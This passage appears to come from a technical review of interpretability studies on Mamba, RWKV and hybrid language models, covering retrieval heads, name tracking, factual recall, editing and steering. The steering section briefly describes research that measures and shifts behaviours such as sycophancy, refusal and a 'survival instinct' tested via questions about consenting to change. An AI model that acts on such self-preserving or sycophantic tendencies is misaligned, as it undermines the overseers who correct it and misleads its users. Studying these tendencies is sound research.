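They also compared pretrained Pythia and Mamba models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models read a phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, even though Mamba generally has slightly lower perplexity at the same size. Question answering showed a milder version of the same pattern. The 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs grew longer.

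Capacity in bits cannot explain the phone book result. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, and even with the names they would take up only part of the 32,000-bit state in the example. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point about copying, where the larger Mamba models failed on texts that their states could have held. A more likely cause is interference between pairs with overlapping keys, which can start long before the state is full. So even if two models both retrieve by association, the one that keeps a separate record of every token will do it more accurately.

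### Gather heads and aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for the components behind the gap in models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and lists "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port" on separate lines. The model has to respond with a letter, so it must both identify the correct answer and find the letter next to it.

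Two kinds of head do this in sequence:

- *A gather head* works at the line break after each option. It collects the letter and the text of the option there, so that one position summarises the whole line.
- *An aggregate head*, in a later layer, works at the end of the prompt. It reads the four line breaks, gives most weight to the one that holds the right option, and passes on its letter.

Gathering is a form of association and aggregating is a form of retrieval, though the unit is a whole line instead of a single token. Lieberum and others had already described both heads in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) had shown more generally that masking a small set of heads in a Llama 2 model damages its ability to find a sentence in a long text, while masking random other heads does not.

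In Mamba, the implied weights of earlier tokens can take the place of attention weights. Each channel in the original Mamba has its own table of these weights, so Bick and colleagues treat each of the 8,192 channels in a layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B as a head. Mamba-2 has fewer, larger heads. The third model in this part of the study is Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, meaning it was trained to reproduce the transformer's activations and outputs.

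They located the heads in three steps:

1. They removed layers from the end of the model, one after another. Scores on knowledge benchmarks declined steadily, but the MMLU score held until one particular layer was gone, and then it collapsed. They kept the smallest model that still worked.
2. They removed each remaining layer on its own and put it back. The last two layers were critical for MMLU but hardly affected the knowledge benchmarks.
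3. They switched off individual heads in those two layers, then removed all except the critical ones.

The table gives the MMLU scores of these pruned models in per cent. Guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds kept | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
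| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

Bick and colleagues tested what the remaining heads do by restricting them to the proposed pattern. Gather heads could move information only within an option, and aggregate heads could read only the ends of the options. MMLU scores stayed the same in all three models, which is good evidence that the pattern is sufficient.

In Llama, neither kind of head works without the other. The two recurrent models still score 36% to 42% with only one kind, so their heads depend on each other less than the paper's description of a collapse to near-random levels implies.

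Single heads also matter less in the full model than in the pruned models. Bick and colleagues gave the full Llama model a list of 20 words, each paired with a number, and asked it for one of the numbers. It answered correctly 85.6% of the time with all its heads, 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads in the full model must do similar work.

The evidence that the mechanism is universal comes mainly from Falcon-Mamba, which was not trained to imitate Llama. Its critical heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, at nearly the same relative depth as Llama's, which are in layers 16 and 17 of 32. Llamba's are also in layers 16 and 17, but it was trained to imitate Llama and could have inherited the arrangement. Bick and colleagues expect their findings to apply broadly to other recurrent models, but they did not test RWKV.

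They also note an apparent conflict with the previous section, where Mamba usually retrieved within one layer, and attribute it to that work's shallow models and synthetic tasks. The length of the answer options may also matter. An option is often longer than the four tokens that Mamba's convolution covers, so a single layer cannot bind the letter to the option's text through its convolution alone.

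### What the benchmarks lose

Pruning also removes knowledge, so Bick and colleagues used the unpruned models for other benchmarks. They disabled each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell on the word-and-number lists. They then disabled the top 10, 20 or 30 heads together. The table shows scores before and after disabling 20. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from a web page in the prompt. The last column averages six benchmarks that need little retrieval.

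| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 68.1 → 38.1 | 27.3 → 9.4 | 90.8 → 79.5 | 68.5 → 64.8 |
| Llamba-8B (recurrent) | 60.7 → 59.0 | – | 20.0 → 18.6 | 69.1 → 68.6 |
| Llamba-3B (recurrent) | 52.5 → 41.3 | – | 21.3 → 18.1 | 63.8 → 63.1 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 65.1 → 57.3 | 60.5 → 27.6 | 91.7 → 75.1 | 70.6 → 67.5 |

With the heads disabled, Llama loses most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but little of it on the knowledge benchmarks. The effect also depends on how a question is asked. Disabling the same number of heads lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 54.9% to 47.3% when the researchers compared the likelihoods of the answers, but from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to answer the same questions in a conversation.

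Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU is primarily a test of retrieval, partly because the pruned Llama scored 66% on it but only 39% on the knowledge benchmarks. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that could find an answer's letter but didn't know any of the answers would score 25%. The pruned Llama must still know many answers, and it may do badly on the knowledge benchmarks because it has lost the late layers it needs to judge the likelihood of a full answer.

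### Weaker aggregation in recurrent models

Removing 20 heads hardly lowers Llamba-8B's performance. Bick and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since each recurrent head aggregates poorly and the model spreads aggregation over many heads. This explanation fits the number of aggregate heads the pruned models need, which is one in Llama, two in Llamba and four in Falcon-Mamba. But Llamba-8B's SWDE score started at 20%, so it had little room to fall, and Llamba-3B lost a fifth of its MMLU score.

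One part of the argument for redundancy needs checking, because a list of heads attributed to Llama-3.1-8B may belong to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The paper contrasts two strong aggregate heads in Llama-3.1-8B with weaker ones in Llamba, and refers to a list of the 50 most important heads in each model. Neither of the two strong heads is on the Llama-3.1-8B list. All 50 heads on that list are numbered below 24, although the model has 32 heads per layer, and the six strongest heads of Llama-3.2-3B appear among the list's top eleven with the same layer and head numbers.

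The weight tables show that the weights of Llama's heads change sharply from one token to the next, while those of the recurrent heads change smoothly. The recurrent models' gather heads mistakenly pick up tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads read the right line break together with its neighbours. A recurrent state changes gradually as tokens come in, which makes it hard to pick out one position without the next.

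Bick and colleagues tested whether aggregation is the bottleneck by replacing Llamba layers with Llama layers. They first trained each Llamba layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer and assembled the results. This model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with the original from Llama. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. Replacing only the known aggregate head in that layer gave 44%, and replacing a second head as well gave the full 50%. About half of the MMLU gap therefore comes from two heads in one layer. This is strong evidence about where Llamba's deficit lies, though a recurrent model trained from the start might organise retrieval differently.

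### Where retrieval settles in hybrid models

If aggregation is the weakest skill of recurrent layers, a hybrid model might leave it to its attention layers. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues stopped nine selected attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position of the prompt, leaving the Mamba-2 layers intact. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%, so the recurrent layers could not make up for the loss. Bick and colleagues disabled only attention heads in their benchmark tests of Zamba2, so those results don't show what the model's recurrent heads contribute.

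*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) switched off all attention in three hybrids: RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which combines attention with Mamba layers. The models had to find one inserted sentence in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. All three scored 0% without attention, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question, a method known to help recurrent models. In most of these tests, attention was on while the models read the prompt and off only while they wrote the answer. Their recurrent states had therefore formed normally, but the models still could not use them to find the sentence.

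With about 15% of its attention heads active, Jamba retrieved almost perfectly and lost only 6 points on MMLU, compared with 42 points when all attention was off. Its score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, fell by less than 10 points in both cases. RecurrentGemma-2B's accuracy was 50.3% with normal attention. Blocking its attention to the inserted sentence while it answered lowered accuracy to 3.7%, and letting it attend only to that sentence raised accuracy to 85.7%.

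Michalak and Abreu show experimentally that retrieval needs attention. They also conclude that it depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. A recurrent layer could prepare what attention later reads, for instance by gathering, and switching off attention would not reveal this.

A later experiment found such a contribution. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) turned the transformer Llama-3.2-1B into a hybrid. They ranked its 512 attention heads on the word-and-number task, kept the best ones and trained recurrent heads to replace the others. On retrieval-heavy benchmarks, the model reached 49.2% of the original's average score with no attention heads, 88.3% with 5 and 95.0% with 10. Its knowledge scores matched the original's even with no attention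 heads.

The researchers then disabled each head in turn in a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads. Eleven of the attention heads and 5 of the recurrent heads were crucial for retrieval. Reducing the recurrent state size from 64 to 8 lowered accuracy on the word-and-number task from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%. So attention does most of the retrieval in this hybrid, and the recurrent state does some. This is partly because the researchers had kept only the attention heads that retrieved best in the transformer.

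### What the recurrent layers do in hybrids

Recurrent layers matter more than attention on some measures other than retrieval. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each kind of component from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 6 of attention, and Falcon-H1-0.5B runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side in every layer.

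| Perplexity | Complete | Without attention | Without recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Qwen figures are hard to interpret because removing a layer also removed its MLP, and there were three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. The Falcon figures are easier to interpret because the MLPs stayed in place. Koutsiaris (2026), in *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, found the same order in small models trained from scratch, where perplexity was 239 without attention and 315 without the recurrent part. He trained each version only once and did not match their sizes.

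None of this contradicts the retrieval results, because perplexity averages over all tokens and only a small share of them depend on recall. Borobia and colleagues did not include a retrieval test. Removing either part reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance in both hybrids, but removing the same number of random components lowered average benchmark accuracy just as much, so we cannot tell from their accuracy scores what each part does.

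### Carrying findings over to hybrids

Findings about retrieval heads in transformers are likely to carry over to the attention layers of a hybrid. Zamba2 developed retrieval heads in training, and Llama's kept their role after conversion. *HydraHead* (2026) uses an analysis of what individual heads do in a pretrained model to guide the design of a hybrid.

Findings from pure Mamba are less safe to apply to hybrids. Mamba-130M performs induction through the state of layer 17 because it has no other way to reach distant tokens. A hybrid can also reach them through attention, so it may never develop that circuit, or may use it only for short distances. None of the studies described here has traced induction in a hybrid. One could test this by repeating the patching experiments on Jamba, replacing the recurrent state just before the second [A] in some runs and blocking attention to the first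 pair in others.

The answer may also depend on how the hybrid is built and trained. RecurrentGemma's attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, so information from earlier tokens has to pass through the recurrent layers or a chain of several attention layers. When Bick and colleagues kept four complete attention layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the hybrid reached between 89.3% and 98.3% of the original's retrieval score, depending on which four layers they kept. Borobia and colleagues cite a finding by Benfeghoul and others that hybrids converted from trained transformers often bypass their recurrent part, which would make them poor evidence about hybrids trained as hybrids from the start.

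Larger hybrids have been studied less in this way. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026), which tests Qwen3.5 hybrids of up to 27 billion parameters, reports that the larger ones remain robust when they can use only 1 to 128 retrieved tokens of the context. This is consistent with attention fetching a few exact tokens while the recurrent layers carry the rest, but the result can be explained without a recurrent state. Gemma 3, which mixes two kinds of attention and has no recurrent state, was similarly robust when it read only a fiftieth of the context. None of the hybrids in these studies contains RWKV layers, so it remains unknown whether attention would take over retrieval from RWKV as it does from Mamba.

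## Name tracking and factual recall in Mamba

Researchers have also searched Mamba for two mechanisms, both more complicated than induction, that others first mapped in transformers. One selects the right name from several in a sentence. The other recalls a fact the model learned in training, such as which sport Michael Jordan played.

### The name circuit in GPT-2

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and a model can solve it by choosing the name that does not repeat. In 2022, Kevin Wang and others traced how the transformer GPT-2 small does this. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes two groups of attention heads in their circuit. Name mover heads attend from the last token to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and raise the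 logit for that name, while negative name mover heads lower it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a third group, the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong answer, "John". The circuit can tell the two names apart by where the repeated name first occurred or by which name it is. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites a regression that weights the position signal at 2.31 and the token signal at 0.99, so GPT-2 seems to rely mainly on position.

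### A bottleneck in layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a comparable circuit in Mamba-370M, a 48-layer model trained on the Pile. They chose it because it is the smallest Mamba model that does the task well, with about 96% accuracy. Their prompts contained three names, as in "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ...", where the correct next word is "Lucas". They found that two-name prompts were too simple and gave misleading results.

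They first replaced the input of one layer at one position with its value from a prompt with a different answer. This had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0). Removing each layer's output in turn identified the same two layers.

These tests cannot distinguish a layer that moves information between tokens from one that only processes each token in place. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore fed activations from the corrupted prompt into every layer's convolution, at all positions. The recurrent state receives its input from the convolution, so this also corrupts what the state passes on. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, though its role is still unknown. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it probably works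 mostly on single tokens.

Layer 39 delivers its result to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In a circuit found by an automated method, removing all of the layer's connections from other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. The name mover heads also bring a name to the last position.

### Names enter the state one token late

Mamba-370M writes names into layer 39's state one token late, the same delay that other researchers found in induction. For example, the contribution that persists for "Lauren" comes from the next token, "went". Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the name to that token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the four parts of the convolution separately and found that the one that mattered reads the previous token, so layer 39 moves the name itself.

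They also noticed that the part of the convolution that reaches back three tokens is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. The convolution therefore covers three tokens instead of four. The induction circuit in Mamba-130M would still fit in this window, because it has to reach back only two tokens.

Wang and colleagues also found the delay in an early analysis of the same task. They replaced both names in the prompt, patched the input to the recurrent state at each layer and position, and measured the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. This difference changed only when they patched the token immediately after one of the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a different method, so the delay is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

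The IOI result also makes it harder to explain the delay as part of how Mamba forms pairs. In induction, the layer has to combine two tokens before it writes them. In IOI, it could apparently write the name immediately, but it still does so only at the next token, and neither group knows why.

### How the state represents a name

If Mamba stores names as directions, adding and subtracting vectors should change one name into another. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to layer 39's recurrent state over 50 to 100 prompts for each name in each of the five places where a name can occur. To turn "Lucas" into "Martha", they computed

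$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\bar{x}_{\text{Lucas}}+\bar{x}_{\text{Martha}}$$

at the token after the name. In more than 95% of cases, the logit of the new name then exceeded that of the old one. Simply replacing $x$ with the average for the new name worked less well, probably because it also discards whatever else the vector contains.

The averages for the first three name positions are interchangeable. A "Martha" vector from the third position works in the first, so layer 39 doesn't seem to depend on where in the list a name occurred. This may be a real difference from GPT-2, where position is the stronger signal. However, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that other parts of the model might correct a vector with the wrong position, which would hide the effect of position.

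The fourth and fifth names, which are the repeated ones, are much less compatible with the first three, so the model may mark them as repetitions. Layer 39's convolution cannot do this alone, because the words around the name are nearly the same in "and Lauren went" as in "and Isaac gave". An earlier layer has probably compared the names, unless the convolution uses the verb to tell the two clauses apart.

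Nobody has traced this comparison, the central step of the task, in Mamba. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found where the model collects the names and where it delivers the answer, but they found no counterpart to GPT-2's S-inhibition heads. Their results are stronger evidence that the two models share a last step than that they share an algorithm. The models also store names differently, since GPT-2 can look up each name at its own position while Mamba has to keep all of them in its state.

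### Adapting the search for circuits

Most of the methods needed only small changes. Edge attribution patching, for example, estimates how much each connection between layers matters without patching the connections one by one. It multiplies the change in a layer's output by the gradient of the result, which indicates how strongly the result responds to that change. The usual version adds up the estimates for all positions, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the positions separate to follow each name. They also split the convolution into its parts, which have no equivalent in a transformer.

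The automated search found a subset of Mamba's connections that is sufficient for the task, with about 85% accuracy. The subset is hard to interpret as an algorithm because more than half of the first 41 layers still receive all five names directly from the embedding. The tools have not produced an explanation of Mamba as clear as the one for GPT-2.

### Where Mamba recalls facts

To recall a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport, the model has to retrieve the answer from its weights, whereas in IOI the answer is in the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) studied factual recall in Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, and in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size.

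They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt about Pelé, for whom the answer is soccer. They then repeated the Pelé run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Jordan run, and measured what share of the probability "basketball" had lost between the two original runs was restored.

Averaged over 400 facts, patches to the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt ("played") in the late layers. The effect at "played" is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there. The effect at "Jordan" suggests that the model retrieves information about Jordan as soon as it has processed his full name. Earlier studies had found strong effects in the same two places in GPT models.

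The shift between them is abrupt in Mamba. Patching the last token of the prompt has hardly any effect up to about layer 46, but restores almost the whole answer after that. Sharma and colleagues found a less sharp division in Pythia.

The components match less well than the locations. In Pythia, the MLPs matter at the subject and attention matters at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the recurrent state matters mainly at the end, as attention does, but no component matters only at the subject. The gate comes closest, but its effect is weak. The matrix that produces the layer's final output matters in both places, which makes sense because a Mamba layer has no separate MLP.

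Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern arises because the models process text in order. A model can first identify the subject at the end of the subject's name, and information retrieved there can be used at any later token. If so, other architectures that predict the next token should develop the same pattern.

### Editing a fact

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether they could overwrite facts with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method developed for transformers. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. For the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix at the end of the subject's name. The researcher finds a value $v$ that would make the model answer "England", then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$. In simplified form, the change is

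$$\Delta=\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Adding $\Delta$ to $W$ gives $(W+\Delta)k=v$ and leaves the output for any key perpendicular to $k$ unchanged. ROME also uses statistics on typical keys to limit side effects, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains.

In a transformer, $W$ is an MLP's output matrix. Mamba has no such matrix, so Sharma and colleagues tried three others: the one that feeds the convolution and the recurrent state, the one that feeds the gate, and the one that produces the layer's output. They edited 2,000 facts and checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one, whether this held when they rephrased the prompt, and whether similar subjects kept their correct answers. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one poor result lowers it considerably.

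Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores in a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix worked best, in line with its large role in recall. Edits to it and to the gate became less effective after about layer 43, around where the information leaves the subject. Early-layer edits to the matrix that feeds the recurrent state did not carry over well to rephrased prompts, and edits to the gate were unreliable in some middle layers. Editing works in both architectures, but researchers have to edit a different matrix in each.

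The edits are weaker evidence about where Mamba stores a fact. Editing can insert a new fact at so many locations that success at one does not show that the old fact was stored there. Research on transformers has the same problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports surprising differences between the layers that patching identifies and those where editing works best.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a linear approximation, $\beta Js+b$, could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ and the answer. The matrix $J$ and the vector $b$ are averages from five examples of a relation, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The approximation reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia. It failed in both models for relations with many possible answers. By this measure, facts are about equally easy to read out from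 the two models, and neither model represents all facts in the same way.

### Blocking information between tokens

Patching shows where information is at a given layer. Researchers who study transformers use attention knockout to find out which tokens that information comes from. They set the attention weight from one token to another to zero in several consecutive layers and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

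Mamba has implied weights that one could remove in the same way. In the notation used earlier for its state, position $k$ contributes

$$q_t^{\top}\Big[\Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}F_a(c_j)\Big)\circ b_k v_k^{\top}\Big]$$

to the output at position $t$, and a researcher can subtract this term. But the convolution has already copied information from position $k$ into the next three positions, and their terms remain. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about "Music" can still reach the end of the prompt through "is" and "owned". Sharma and colleagues tried the subtraction and found that Mamba could often still refer to the token they had blocked. The nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate what else they would have to subtract.

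They instead replaced the token's vector before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of other text, in ten layers at a time. This stops the leak but hides the token from all later positions, not only the last one. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer in the first layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation, lowered it by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

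Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the direct method and set single implied weights to zero. They tested Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 models of similar sizes and Falcon-Mamba-7B, and compared them with GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. In the main experiments, they used 672 facts that all the compared models recalled correctly and blocked paths in nine layers at a time. The table shows how the probability of the correct answer changed when they blocked the path from different tokens to the last one.

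| Blocked tokens | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Falls in later middle layers | Falls in later middle layers | Falls in later middle layers |
| Relation | Falls most in early layers | Falls, then rises, in late layers | Falls, then rises, in late layers |
| First token | Falls | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Falls, then rises, in late layers | Little effect |

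The effect of the subject is the best evidence for a shared pattern because it appears in every model family tested. In the Mamba models, it is strongest at about 70% of the depth. This agrees well with layers 43 to 48 of 64 in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, although the two groups blocked information differently.

Two studies appear to conflict on which layers of Mamba depend on the words that express the relation. Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba needs these words in its early and middle layers, which they considered similar to GPT. Endy and colleagues found a strong dependence only in late layers, which they consider a difference from GPT-2. Both may be right about Mamba. Its early layers could pass information about the relation from one word to the next, and its late layers could pass the result to the last token. Only Sharma and colleagues' method would detect the first stage.

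Off-by-one writing could also explain the difference, but neither group tested this. If Mamba writes "Music" into its state at "is", blocking "is" also blocks information about the subject. Endy and colleagues would count this as an effect of the relation. Repeating the experiment while blocking only the first word after the subject would show how much of the difference comes from the delay.

The effect of the first token has a more familiar cause in transformers. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant, and many heads use the first token for this. Mamba's implied weights don't have to add up to a fixed total.

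In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's path to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to almost 1, however uncertain the model had been. This result is still unexplained. The researchers used only facts that the models already answered correctly, so the intervention may simply make a model more confident in its first choice. Testing it on facts that Mamba gets wrong would settle this.

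Endy and colleagues also divided Mamba's channels by how slowly they forget. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels between the subject and the last token, while blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. This is largely expected from the architecture, since a channel that forgets quickly retains little about a subject several tokens back.

### What RWKV could add

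No known study has examined IOI in RWKV, or located or edited facts in it. RWKV would be a useful test case because it combines a recurrent state with something like an MLP. Mamba lacks a component that is active only at the subject, which could be because it is recurrent or because it has a single merged block. If RWKV's channel-mixing block had its effect at the subject and its time-mixing block had its effect at the end of the prompt, the merged block would be the more likely reason. The channel-mixing block's output matrix would also be the natural place to try ROME.

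Knockout should be somewhat easier in RWKV-4 than in Mamba, because a researcher could remove one token's term from both running sums when computing a later output. The token shift would still carry information from that token, but within a layer only to the next position.

### Prompt facts in hybrid models

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, September 2026) tests how two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, recall facts from the prompt rather than from training. After a model read a context, the researchers discarded either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state, then asked a question. On questions about a small dictionary or list in the context, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy with only the keys and values, and none with only the recurrent state.

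The result was the opposite for an instruction such as "Answer only in French". With only the recurrent state, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy in using the right language. With only the attention memory, accuracy fell to about 1%, although the models could still name the language when asked.

Discarding half of the memory puts a model in a state that never occurs in training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the dictionary value from the attention memory's context and was in the language requested in the recurrent state's context. This shows that the value comes from the attention memory when the two memories disagree, although the recurrent state may still contain a trace of its own value.

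The errors the models make with only the recurrent state suggest that it preserves the meanings and parts of words better than the exact words. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they often incorrectly identified "sleep" as a list word. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", they incorrectly identified "sunlight" as one. They rarely made this mistake when the word was unrelated to the list, or when only one of its parts had occurred.

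The same need not be true of pure Mamba models, which have no attention. Mamba-370M keeps the names in its state distinct enough to choose between them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) likewise reports that earlier content stays readable from the state of Mamba models while its visibility in the residual stream changes.

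## Reading and steering the residual stream and the recurrent state

Researchers can also study a model without tracing a circuit, by reading information from its internal vectors or changing them to steer its output. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues took three such methods developed on transformers and tried them on recurrent models. Theirs was the main early test to include RWKV, although they tried only two of the methods on it.

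### Steering vectors

The first method, contrastive activation addition, changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. Researchers compute this vector from pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer. In one pair, the question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the answer letter after layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts, the steering vector is

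$$d_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell \text{ for the behaviour}]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell \text{ for its opposite}].$$

Anything the two sets of prompts share, such as the wording of the questions, cancels out. The researcher then adds $m\,d_\ell$ to the residual stream while the model answers a new question. A positive multiplier $m$ should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely.

Paulo and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct. They compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset, and fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also compared the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 with Llama-2-7B-chat.

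Steering worked best in the middle layers of all four models. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering hardly changed sycophancy in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, but its behaviour changed consistently with the multiplier, while a larger multiplier sometimes had a smaller effect in Llama.

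These experiments show that adding a vector can steer all three architectures, but they provide little evidence about which is easiest to steer. For each behaviour and multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect. This favours a model with erratic responses, because the largest of many noisy values will be high, and may explain part of Llama's lead over RWKV. They also did not rescale the steering vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier can be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. Differences in training also complicate the comparisons, except between Mamba and BTLM, which had similar training.

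### Steering through the state

In a recurrent model, researchers can also intervene on the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages for this state and added the result to it, a method they called state steering. This also changed the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV-5.

Steering both the residual stream and the state usually worked slightly better than steering only one, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the two interventions overlap, because a change to the residual stream also alters what later layers write into their states.

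Steering the recurrent state takes only one intervention, whereas steering the residual stream involved adding the vector at every token during generation. RWKV-5 wrote a story in French after a vector was added to its state once, just before its response to "Tell me a story about dogs". The vector came from a single pair of instructions, "Use French" minus "Write in English". Afendulev and colleagues later found that the recurrent state of hybrid models carries instructions about the language of the answer, which fits this result well.

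The published stories are selected examples, and some show that steering too strongly degrades the output. With a vector for the style of a text message, a multiplier of 1 produced a message mainly about new headphones, with a hashtag about a happy dog. A multiplier of 2 produced only "U ok?"

More recent results suggest that the best place to intervene varies even within the Mamba family, so a steering method that works on one version may fail on the next. Wang and Reid steered models towards naming a chosen concept. Editing the residual stream and the recurrent state together raised the number of successes from 114 to 333 out of 335 in Mamba-2, and from 130 to 621 out of 621 in Nemotron, a hybrid. In Mamba-3, the newest version, editing the state alone succeeded in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both never succeeded.

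### The tuned lens

The second method reads a model's prediction before the last layer. Its simplest form is the logit lens, which skips all remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ directly to the residual stream. This often works poorly in early layers, because they may represent information in different coordinates from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction:

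$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U,\qquad \text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on RWKV-4 with 3 billion, and compared them with Pythia. All the models were trained on the Pile. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth in all three architectures.

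Mamba's lens perplexity was higher than Pythia's or RWKV-4's at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's embeddings. Unlike the other two models, Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score the next token, so a lens on its first layers predicts that the current token will repeat. A model can share this matrix whether it uses attention or recurrence.

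The steady improvement is also limited evidence of similarity. The method works on any model whose layers add to a residual stream, and the stream naturally approaches its final value as fewer layers remain. Two models' predictions could both improve steadily even if their intermediate layers predict quite different words. Pythia and Mamba have the same tokenizer, so researchers could compare their intermediate predictions token by token at the same relative depth.

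### Probes that recover the true answer

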